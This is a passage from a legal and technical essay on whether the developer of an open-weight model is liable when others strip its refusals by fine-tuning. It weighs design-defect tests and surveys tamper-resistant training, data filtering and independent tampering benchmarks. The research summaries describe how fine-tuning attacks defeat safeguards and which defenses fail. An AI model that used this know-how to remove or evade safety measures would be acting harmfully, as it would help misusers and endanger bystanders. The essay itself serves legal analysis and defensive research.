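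Purdue could also stop shipping the old tablets and wait for existing stocks to run out, which D can't do with published weights. Each user who wanted to crush the new tablets had to overcome the barrier with every dose, whereas the first expert to remove a model's safeguards can share the altered copy and spare everyone else the effort. Laboratory tests of a tablet can reasonably focus on what an ordinary user can do, but tests of a model's safeguards should also cover what the most skilled people likely to share an altered copy can do.

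## Weighing the risks and benefits of a model that can be retrained

Even if a court accepts that D's weights are a product and that neither A's changes nor the stranger's crime relieves D of liability, P and the pupil still have to show that the design was defective. In most states they would do so by comparing it with a safer design. That comparison is difficult because the ability to retrain the model let A strip the refusals and also let B build its tutor.

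### The test in the *Restatement* and in California

Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that omitting that design "renders the product not reasonably safe". A trivial improvement is therefore not enough. Defectiveness is judged at the time the defendant sold or distributed the product. D released its model in June 2026, so a method invented in 2027 would not help P.

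California's version comes from Tobriner's opinion for the state Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site, was raising lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. A piece of falling lumber hit him as he jumped clear. His expert said the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that the arms would have turned the loader into a crane and that belts would have slowed an operator's escape. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge's definition of a defect was too demanding.

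Jury instruction 1204 now puts the *Barker* test into practice. Under the 2026 edition, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The claimant then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what costs and disadvantages that design would have had. The judge can add other factors.

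The burden of proof could easily decide P's case. Suppose a stronger safeguard would have prevented $20 million of harm, and the experts disagree about whether it would have cost D and its users $10 million or $30 million. If the jurors can't tell who is right, P loses under Section 2(b) but wins in California. Tobriner justified the California rule by saying that the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". That is at least as true of D, which knows what it trained the model on, what it tested and what it decided not to try.

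Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from testing for risks, because a company that investigates a danger also creates evidence that it knew about it. California's rule probably reduces this problem, because a developer that had run no tests would have little evidence to show a jury when it had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Section 2(b) also requires an alternative design, whereas in California its feasibility is only one factor. In theory, P could win in California without identifying a safer model. But Tobriner said to look for "excessive preventable danger", and it is hard to call a danger preventable if nobody knew how to prevent it.

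### Why the consumer's expectations rarely help

Under *Barker*, claimants can also establish a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half the states have abandoned or restricted this test in favor of risk-utility, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024).

Even where courts still apply the consumer expectations test, it suits P badly because P never used D's model. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 federal appeal about fertilizer that a criminal had made into a weapon. An injured person's claim against the manufacturer failed because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. D could similarly argue that people who download open weights know how easily fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

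California law is more favorable to bystanders. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) quote an appeals court that defined users to include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable. But the notes confine the test to products whose basic safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few jurors have experience of how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. The pupil might do better with this test against B, since parents have expectations about a children's tutor.

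### Putting the comparison into numbers

The risk-utility comparison can be written as a formula. Leaving out a safer design is unreasonable when

C < d(1 − s)H

H is the expected harm from modified copies of the model. For example, a one in a hundred chance of a $4 billion disaster is an expected harm of $40 million. The safeguard deters a share d of the misuse, but a share s of the people it deters will switch to another model and do the same damage, so the harm it prevents is d(1 − s)H. C is the full cost of the safer design, including the developer's expense and any loss to lawful users.

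This elaborates on a well-known formula for negligence. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. California's instruction gives jurors factors to consider rather than a calculation, but Hand's formula shows which facts matter most.

The table uses invented figures to compare two safeguards that D might have added. The broad one makes all of the model's refusals harder to remove. The narrow one protects only against detailed help with biological weapons, so it addresses less of the harm but also interferes less with lawful work.

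| | Broad safeguard | Narrow safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm it addresses (H) | $40m | $10m |
| Share of misuse deterred (d) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full cost (C) | $17m | $3m |
| Harm avoided if nobody switches (s = 0) | $24m | $8m |
| Harm avoided if half switch (s = 0.5) | $12m | $4m |
| Share switching at which cost equals harm avoided | 29% | 62.5% |

If nobody switches, the broad safeguard avoids $24 million of harm for $17 million, and D's model is defective without it. If half of the deterred misusers switch, the safeguard avoids only $12 million of harm, and D was entitled to leave it out. The narrow safeguard is worth its cost in both cases, so D was unreasonable to omit it. Whether the law should count substitution is a separate dispute, and a real claimant would also need evidence for d and C.

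Substitution matters much less when the harm is accidental. B was not looking for a model with weak refusals, so if D's refusals had survived the fine-tuning, B would have had a safer tutor. Suppose half of the $40 million comes from accidents like the pupil's and half from deliberate misuse. Even if half of the deterred misusers switch to another model, the broad safeguard avoids $12 million of accidental harm and $6 million of deliberate harm. That $18 million is just above the safeguard's cost, so the model is defective after all.

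The formula also assumes that the substitute is as dangerous as the original. The safeguard does more good than the formula shows if misusers have to use a less capable model instead, and less good if they switch to something more dangerous. After Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush, many users seem to have turned to heroin, which was worse.

A claimant needs only one reasonable alternative design, so it makes sense to propose a narrow one. But the proposed safeguard has to address the misuse that caused the injury. If the stranger used A's copy to write malware, it doesn't help P to prove that D should have protected its model against questions about biological weapons.

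### What people gain from retraining

Lawful users are likely to bear much of C, since a safeguard strong enough to frustrate A may also frustrate them. But C should include only the benefits that the safer design would take away. Many advantages of openness don't depend on changing the weights, and a model that people could download but not retrain would keep most of them.

Adaptation is the benefit that depends most directly on retraining. A hospital can teach a model its own abbreviations, and speakers of a language with little text online can improve a model that handles it badly. Users can do some of this without fine-tuning by putting instructions and documents into each request, but that becomes slow and expensive when there is a lot to teach. A safeguard that blocked all retraining would remove nearly all of this benefit, while one that blocked only retraining on dangerous subjects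 might not affect most people who modify models.

**Privacy** depends mainly on being able to run the model locally. A law firm that does this can keep client files on its own computers even if it can't change the weights. It needs to retrain the model only if it wants the model to learn from those files.

Research sometimes needs what a safeguard would prevent. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer fine-tuning an open-weight model so that criminals can't use it to cause a pandemic, which would unavoidably make the model less useful for legitimate biology. Safety researchers also depend on retraining, but not all of that research requires published weights. Henderson's team ran some of its experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

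Competition is the hardest benefit to value. A small company can build a specialized product on another developer's model without paying for pretraining, and once it has the weights, the developer can't raise the price or cut off access. The company's customers benefit too, even if they have never heard of the developer.

D would want to count all of this. But if it also argues that misusers would just switch to another open model, it has to accept that many lawful modifiers could do the same. Suppose that $12 million of the broad safeguard's $17 million cost is lost adaptation, and that modifiers recover half of that value by using other models. The cost falls to $11 million, which is less than the $12 million of harm avoided when half of the misusers switch, so the safeguard is now worth having. The two rates may differ, since a criminal may need only one good answer while a business may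 have built a product around D's model.

Retraining mostly benefits people other than those it endangers. In *Barker*, a seat belt might have protected or trapped the same man. Here, P gains nothing from modifiers' ability to retrain D's model. Ramakrishnan fears that because product liability grew up to protect consumers, courts will give users' interests too much weight in such cases. This is a real risk, but the current California instruction doesn't require that weighting. It refers to the disadvantages of an alternative design without limiting them to any group, so jurors can consider effects on bystanders as well as on modifiers. The same wording lets D point to patients who might benefit from the biologists' work.

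### Whether a closed model is an alternative design

P's simplest proposal is that D should have kept the weights private and let people use the model over the internet. This was plainly feasible, since many developers do it, and without the weights A could not have altered the model. D's best reply is that a closed model is a different product from one with released weights.

*Caterpillar v. Shears* strongly supports that reply. Cipriano Shears drove a front-end loader for a company that unloaded ships in Brownsville, Texas. The loader came with a removable roll-over frame, made up of four posts and a canopy weighing 700 pounds. Users could remove it in 20 or 30 minutes by undoing 24 bolts and lifting it off with a crane. The company had removed it so that the loader would fit between ships' decks, as federal safety rules allowed. Shears was working in a dusty warehouse when another loader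 hit his from behind. Everyone agreed that the frame would have prevented his injuries, and the jury awarded him and his family more than $5 million in compensation.

The Texas Supreme Court overturned the award in an opinion by Justice Gonzalez. Shears's expert had said that the frame should be permanent or that the loader should not work without it, and had shown that other manufacturers sold such machines. He also suggested that Caterpillar make loaders in different sizes for different jobs. The court held that this was not enough because Shears had offered no safer design that could do everything the model 920 did with its removable frame. A manufacturer does not have to "destroy the utility of his product in order to make it safe". FindLaw's *It Shouldn’t be Necessary to State the Obvious*, a commentary on the case, compares the expert's proposal to making a motorcycle safer by adding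 two wheels and a cab.

D could compare closed models to the fixed-frame loaders. Closed models exist and are safer in one respect, but nobody can run them offline or retrain them without the provider's permission. It would not matter that A had no good reason to remove the refusals, because the court judged the loader by the whole range of its jobs even though Shears was hurt in a warehouse, not between decks.

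The decision helps D less against a claim that D should have published a more durable model. The frame was removable because of low ceilings, so fixing it in place would have defeated the purpose. Developers publish weights so that people can adapt a model, and most people don't need to remove its refusals to do that. If a safeguard existed that resisted A but left B free to fine-tune, a model with that safeguard could do nearly all the same jobs. Federal rules had also approved removing the frame, and D can't point to any similar approval.

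The Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974) supports a similar argument. A passenger in the front of a Volkswagen microbus was injured when it ran off the road and hit a telephone pole. The microbus had a very short front end, which left more room inside for people or cargo. The trial court ruled for the passenger, but the federal appeals court reversed because it thought it unfair to compare the microbus with an ordinary car. LexPlug's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk*, a study aid, summarizes the rule as weighing the vehicle's type, purpose, price and utility against the likelihood and gravity of harm. The Fourth Circuit also stressed that the test was whether the risk was unreasonable, not whether a collision was foreseeable. D could therefore admit that it expected people to strip its model and still argue that the fair comparison is with other open-weight models.

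P has a good answer to part of this. People who rode in a microbus got extra room in return for the extra danger, and they could see how little metal was in front of them. P made no such bargain with D. A court might also describe the product more generally, as a chat model that businesses can adapt. Under that description, closed access starts to look like an alternative design, because B could probably have built its tutor with a closed provider's fine-tuning service.

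D still seems to have the better argument. The closed service would suit B, but not a company that has to keep its data on its own premises or a researcher who wants to examine the weights. If closed access counted as an alternative design for D, the same argument would apply to almost every open-weight model, and courts have usually been unwilling to find a whole category of products defective.

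### Products too dangerous to sell in any form

According to the official commentary that InDret reprints, a claimant must usually show an alternative design even when the complaint is that nobody should have sold this type of product. The commentary gives alcohol, firearms and above-ground swimming pools as examples. Courts have not imposed liability for such widely used products merely because they are dangerous, and have generally thought that legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide whether people should be able to buy them. Open-weight models are newer, but they probably belong in the same group because they have so many lawful users.

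A court might make an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs and impose liability even if no alternative existed. Ramakrishnan quotes the commentary's description of these as products with "low social utility and high degree of danger". The *Restatement*'s example is an exploding cigar, which can't be made safe and still work as a prank. The exception was controversial from the start. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, a law review note about the draft, urged the American Law Institute to remove it and argued that the case law did not support it.

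D's model is useful to far more people than it harms, so it is unlike an exploding cigar. The exception might fit a model trained mainly to write malware or make sexual images of children. It might also fit A's copy, though this is less clear because models without refusals have some legitimate uses. Even if it does, A's copy is not the product D released.

### Whether anybody designs a model's weights

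All these comparisons assume that a model has a design. Ramakrishnan doubts that this description always makes sense, because pretraining finds the weights by automated trial and error, so they are "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that developers design some things, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. If those instructions included putting great weight on pleasing users, a person whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged could fairly call that a bad design. But if the instructions were fine and the developer failed to discover a hidden tendency to misbehave, asking jurors what an alternative design would have cost would confuse them, because the complaint is about how much testing the developer did.

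In another of his examples, a developer has a very useful private model that nobody knows how to protect against catastrophic misuse. The developer gives access to an outside company that is obviously not competent to handle it, and disaster follows. No better version of the model was available, so it was not defective, but the developer made a mistake by giving that company access.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, is more optimistic. She argues that product liability can cope with systems that learn and change, and takes the regulation of medical products as her model. As Ramakrishnan quotes her, claimants could rely on choices that range from "identifying hyperparameters to cleaning training data to testing models". Hyperparameters are settings the developer picks before training, such as the size of each step. Her article came out two years before his, but it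 contains a natural reply to his argument, that choices about training are design choices. Ramakrishnan calls this "true enough", but says a design claim will sometimes distort the significance of those choices.

Sharkey has the stronger argument when the complaint is about durability. People at D chose how to train the model to refuse, what material to leave out of the training data, and whether to try anything stronger, even though they didn't pick the individual weights that produce the refusals. Similarly, a steelmaker chooses the alloy and how to heat it without arranging the crystals in a blade, and a customer can sensibly say that a different choice would have made a tougher blade.

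Ramakrishnan is more convincing about the decision to release. D could have kept its model closed without changing the weights, so the decision to release them is a question about D's conduct. This gives a court another reason to reject closed access as an alternative design, and it gives P a reason to plead negligence as well.

A negligence claim can challenge the release itself, as the drug case *Lance v. Wyeth* showed. Ramakrishnan also quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. The cricket club won because the risk was very small. But American courts can refuse to hear such a claim. Commentary elsewhere in the *Restatement (Third)* recognizes that when a claimant says merely manufacturing a product was careless, competing social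 concerns may justify a ruling that the manufacturer owed no duty. To argue for such a ruling, D would no doubt cite the many people who rely on open models.

P's lawyers would need to keep the two claims separate. Ramakrishnan warns that courts often scrutinize attempts to separate negligence from design defect, and cites a California appeal about a Chevrolet Blazer. The jury had found that the car's design was not defective but that General Motors had designed it negligently, and the court held that the jury could not find both. If P argues only that D designed the model's refusals carelessly, the negligence claim will probably fail along with the design claim. A claim that D was careless to publish the weights when it did, after too little testing or without first trying a more limited release, has a better chance of surviving because it doesn't depend on a design fault.

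## How tamper-resistant training is meant to work

If a court compares D's model only with other open-weight models, P and the pupil need a safer design that people can still download and fine-tune. Researchers have proposed two kinds. In one, the developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning doesn't remove its safeguards. In the other, the developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so a modifier who removes the refusals gains little. The founding papers on both kinds appeared before D released its model in June 2026.

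### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary refusal training does not account for later fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that does, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of its own model and adjusts the original to make the same attack less effective. The researchers had liability in mind. They warn in their introduction that a developer whose model is easy to customize for critical harm may be failing to take reasonable care.

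Tamper-resistant training is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely but has limited computing power. Someone who could afford a large part of the cost of pretraining could train their own model without safeguards.

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which doesn't need to be durable. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers first trained the model to scramble its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, whenever the text concerned the dangerous subject. On its own, this step hid the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. The main phase then repeats a cycle:

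1. The developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points during the attack, the developer measures how well the copy's safeguard is holding up, using examples that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. The developer calculates what change would have made the attacked copy more resistant. Tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps would cost too much, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction for the copy directly to the original.
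4. The developer combines this correction with another that preserves ordinary ability, updates the original weights and discards the copy. These updates to the original form the outer loop.

The researchers ran 750 cycles to protect against dangerous knowledge and 100 to protect refusals.

### The objective in symbols

With slightly simplified notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

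λ₁ E[L₁(attack(θ), D₁)] + λ₂ L₂(θ, D₂)

The first term measures how well the safeguard resists attack. attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and D₁ is the set of examples held back from the attacker. L₁ is a score that is low when the safeguard still works on those examples. E is the average over simulated attacks that differ in their data and the size of their training steps.

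The second term is about ordinary ability. D₂ is a collection of harmless text, and L₂ is a score that rises as the model gets worse at handling it. The positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. L₂ is itself an average, over the passages x in D₂, of

M(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²

M is the usual measure of the model's error in predicting the next word. The function h gives the model's activations, and θ₀ is the weights after the initial safeguard but before the first cycle. The double bars measure the distance between the two sets of activations, so training penalizes changes in how the model processes harmless text.

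How well the training works depends heavily on the choice of L₁. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's prediction error, the error shot up at the start of the simulated attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker lost only a few steps. They did better by maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. At maximum entropy, their model would give the same probability to each of the 128,256 words and word fragments in its vocabulary, so its text on the dangerous subject would be gibberish even after the attack. For refusals, they paired a refusal with a harmful answer to the same request and used a score that is low when the attacked model still favors the refusal.

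### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent. They ran 24 or 26 different attacks on each protected model, each lasting 500 steps, far longer than the attacks simulated during training.

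| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defense | Dangerous knowledge, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defense | General knowledge, TAR before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This was a large improvement over the best competing method, which let biosecurity knowledge recover to 61.3 percent. But general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 points, and the developer can reduce that loss only by accepting less protection. When the researchers raised λ₁ from 1 to 4 for biosecurity, the score after attacks fell from 39.9 to 35.2 percent, and general knowledge fell from 62.5 to 54.7 percent. In the risk-utility comparison, a larger λ₁ would raise both the share of misuse deterred and the loss to lawful users.

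The results make TAR a promising way to suppress specialized knowledge, but it did much less to preserve refusals, which are what A removed. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of a set of test prompts, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Before any attack, the TAR model gave harmful answers more often than the other model, at 31.4 percent compared with 14.7 percent, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers suggest that combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard might help.

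A modifier like B must be able to fine-tune the protected model. The researchers tested this with economics texts. The biosecurity version's score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its score on dangerous questions rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. But they warn that the model may perform badly if a harmless user's data includes material on the blocked subject. A company training a biology tutor might have this problem without knowing why.

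Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around the protection and that it should supplement other measures. After outside researchers found problems with the original experiments, Tamirisa's team corrected its data and code. The team then reported that resistance was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but that by 1,000 steps it varied between runs.

### Self-destructing models and a recent variant

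The idea of rehearsing the attack is older than TAR. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed "task blocking", or training a model so that it gives someone misusing it no head start over a model with random weights. Peter Henderson later co-authored the 2024 work on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards.

Their method also has an inner loop that adapts the model to a harmful task and an outer loop that changes the starting weights so that the adaptation works poorly. They tested it on a very small language model using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to stay good at identifying a person's profession but be hard to adapt to identifying the person's gender, which stood in for a government using AI to pick out members of a minority. They replaced the pronouns with "they" so that identifying gender was not trivial. After fine-tuning,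 the protected model identified gender about as well as a model that started from random weights, and it could still identify professions. A simpler method that didn't simulate the attacker's training had no apparent effect.

The name is a little misleading, because the model keeps working and is only hard to fine-tune for one harmful task. Henderson and colleagues also recognized that the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it, a limit that applies equally to TAR.

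Some later methods try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides fifteen defenses into this kind and those that try to stop harmful learning. In its tests, longer training wore down most such protection. One method of the first kind, CTRAP, simulates a single harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. An attacker would then get a model that no longer refuses but is useless.

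*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) describes a variant meant to block the learning itself. Many units in a neural network produce almost no output when their input is strongly negative. Small changes to that input then make almost no difference, so the gradient used to adjust the weights nearly vanishes. To exploit this, the developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden material and notes which units become more active. The developer then trains the real model to keep the inputs to those units strongly negative while preserving its ordinary abilities. Targeting only these units is meant to limit damage to the rest of the model.

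### Leaving the knowledge out: *Deep Ignorance*

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Ignorance* whether it is better never to teach a model that material. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch on the same general text, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without.

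They filtered the text in two stages. First, a program checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. Second, a small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, could review the rest and keep the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology texts that mentioned pathogens.

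The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong one skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weak one treated the main data the same way but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed about 5 percent. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, filtering added only 0.83 percent to the computation needed for training.

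The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). To measure what they knew about biological threats, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, but first removed those that other models could answer without seeing the question. This was sensible, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full set. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strongly filtered one 35 percent. On a harder version that did not show the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered one 24 percent, which is no better than chance.

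Filtering barely changed general ability. The average score on four general tests was 56.1 percent without filtering, 55.5 percent with the strong filter and 57.9 percent with the weak one. That compares well with TAR's loss of more than ten points, though the two teams used different models and tests. But the filters removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this might have effects standard tests miss.

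The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to the researchers, this was more than ten times what earlier defenses could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not give the models this knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text. This makes sense, since harmless training can uncover knowledge a model already has but can't supply facts it never learned.

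O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps is many for a determined attacker. They think the greater obstacle is obtaining good training material, and note that WMDP and its accompanying data, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They leave open how much effort it would take to assemble truly dangerous material.

Filtering also has a gap, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can still use information supplied in the prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as a good model would. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defenses held when the team combined supplied information with fine-tuning. The gap may matter less than it seems, because a person who already has the right document gets less extra help from the model.

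These models were modest in size and had no chat training, and even the unfiltered one knew fairly little about the subject. A larger model might piece together more from whatever the filter missed. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer that discovers a problem shortly before release can't add filtering without pretraining the model again.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

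Filtering depends on labeling documents correctly, which is hard with billions of them. It also leaves the developer with no version trained on the dangerous material to offer trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Newer methods train the model on that material but are intended to store what it learns in a part of the network that the developer can remove before release.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small part of the network to hold dangerous knowledge. Documents labeled as dangerous could change only the weights in that part, and the model had to process documents labeled as harmless with that part switched off. Documents with uncertain labels could change any weights. After training, the researchers set the weights in the set-aside part to zero. In a smaller experiment, unlabeled examples of the unwanted material still mostly changed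 that part, which makes the method more tolerant of labeling mistakes than filtering is.

They tested the method by removing biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge through fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, about the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after RMU, a common unlearning method meant to suppress knowledge in a finished model. Training with the new method took about 6 percent more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

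Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their model has a shared core and a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. A developer could publish the core alone and give a virology laboratory the core with the virology module. One training run replaces the five that filtering would need to produce the same range of models. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject. But when the researchers tested whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, they used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it.

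Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the approach to finished models. Its method, REX, works on "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and a router that sends each word or word fragment to a few of them. REX copies the experts that the router uses much more often for dangerous text than for general text. It trains the copies to take over the dangerous subject and the original experts to work without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light form of unlearning to clean up any dangerous knowledge that remains.

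On one Qwen model with 35 billion weights, REX cut the score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, and general knowledge fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Jin and colleagues emphasize that the biology score was still only 42.8 percent after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. In that experiment, however, the developer fine-tuned the model with the extra experts in place and deleted them afterward. When the researchers fine-tuned the model after the deletion, as B would, the score rose to 63.0 percent. That is the relevant figure for a dispute about released weights, because a modifier never has the extra experts. The fine-tuning undid about 60 percent of the reduction, although the training data was harmless and contained no life-science material. REX still did better than unlearning alone, which ended at 78.8 percent.

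### Which harms each approach can address

Filtering knowledge out of the training data works best when the harm depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with "propensities", such as a tendency to produce insults or comply with harmful requests, which need no special information. They suspect that this is why other teams that filtered out toxic text did not get reliably safer models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider research and reaches a similar view. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, while filtering for toxicity, refusal or very narrow scientific topics does not. The details of the method also matter, since an attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Several people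 worked on both this review and *Deep Ignorance*, but the review reports results both for and against filtering.

Biological weapons are therefore the clearest case for leaving knowledge out of a model. Cybersecurity is harder, because the knowledge that helps someone break into a network also helps its owner defend it. The approach offers almost nothing against fraud and harassment. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no developer could remove that skill and keep the model useful. The only protection the weights can provide against these uses is a refusal that survives fine-tuning, and TAR's results were weakest on refusals.

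P's choice of safer design would depend on what the stranger asked A's copy. If the answer contained specialized weapons information, P could point to *Deep Ignorance*. If the stranger used the model to write threats or a convincing scam, P would need a design that made refusals durable.

The pupil is harder to protect. Instructions for a dangerous school experiment are mostly ordinary chemistry, and a filter broad enough to remove them would also ruin the tutor's chemistry lessons. The pupil needs a tutor that still refuses after harmless fine-tuning. But Tamirisa and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning on the biology and chemistry safeguards, not on refusals, and the encouraging result in *Deep Ignorance* also concerns missing knowledge. Neither result shows that B's tutor would have kept refusing.

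## Independent tests of tamper resistance

Most results for TAR and similar defenses come from their inventors. An inventor usually picks a few attacks in advance and reports how the defense did, but someone like A can try dozens of attacks and repost only the most successful copy. Other researchers have since tested many of these defenses under conditions closer to A's, and most have done much worse.

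### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering. Six used harmful training examples, two used harmless ones, and one interfered with the model's internal calculations while it ran, without changing the weights.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the length of training and the size of each step. They kept the most harmful result among the altered models that had lost no more than 10 percent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. They needed this limit because heavy fine-tuning can make a model much less capable. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored only 18 percent on the test, down from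 59 percent, and would probably have been little use to a criminal.

The tests measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated grader. The grader gives a refusal 0 and scores other answers up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing they are. A model's overall score is an average, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that it answered 80 percent of the requests.

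Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the smallest models scored lower, mainly because their answers were worse rather than because they refused more often.

The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In a few extra runs, harmful fine-tuning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion to 0.93. Larger models therefore seem at least as easy to alter, though this evidence comes from only two models.

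### What the defenses achieved

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each published by the developers of a different defense. The TAR version lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. It kept some protection after malicious tampering, refusing 38 percent of requests on average, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model.

But the TAR model was badly damaged before anyone tampered with it. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for guessing. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but when Hossain and colleagues gave credit for those, the score rose only to 0.24. Few lawful users would choose it over the original model.

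The size of TAR's benefit also depends on the grader. A second automated grader gave the TAR model an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76, a much wider gap than in the worst-case scores. Anyone relying on these figures would have to say which grader produced them.

The researchers then built seven defenses, using the inventors' recommended settings, and applied each to three models. On the two chat models, four of the defenses, including one called Booster, left the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the score without a defense. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet the models' harmfulness scores after tampering still averaged at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

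Two members of the team had helped to invent one of the defenses it tested, CRL, which trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests differently, so the test was not entirely independent. The team still reported that CRL barely changed the worst case, at 0.87 compared with 0.88. The study covered only defenses meant to preserve refusals, so it does not show whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better.

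### A weak attack and harmless fine-tuning

Several of these defenses were built to resist weaker attacks than those in the main experiments. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested weak attacks, with at most 64 training steps and data containing 2 percent harmful examples. They tuned the settings of two defenses to resist these attacks, then searched again for the most damaging weak attack on each tuned model.

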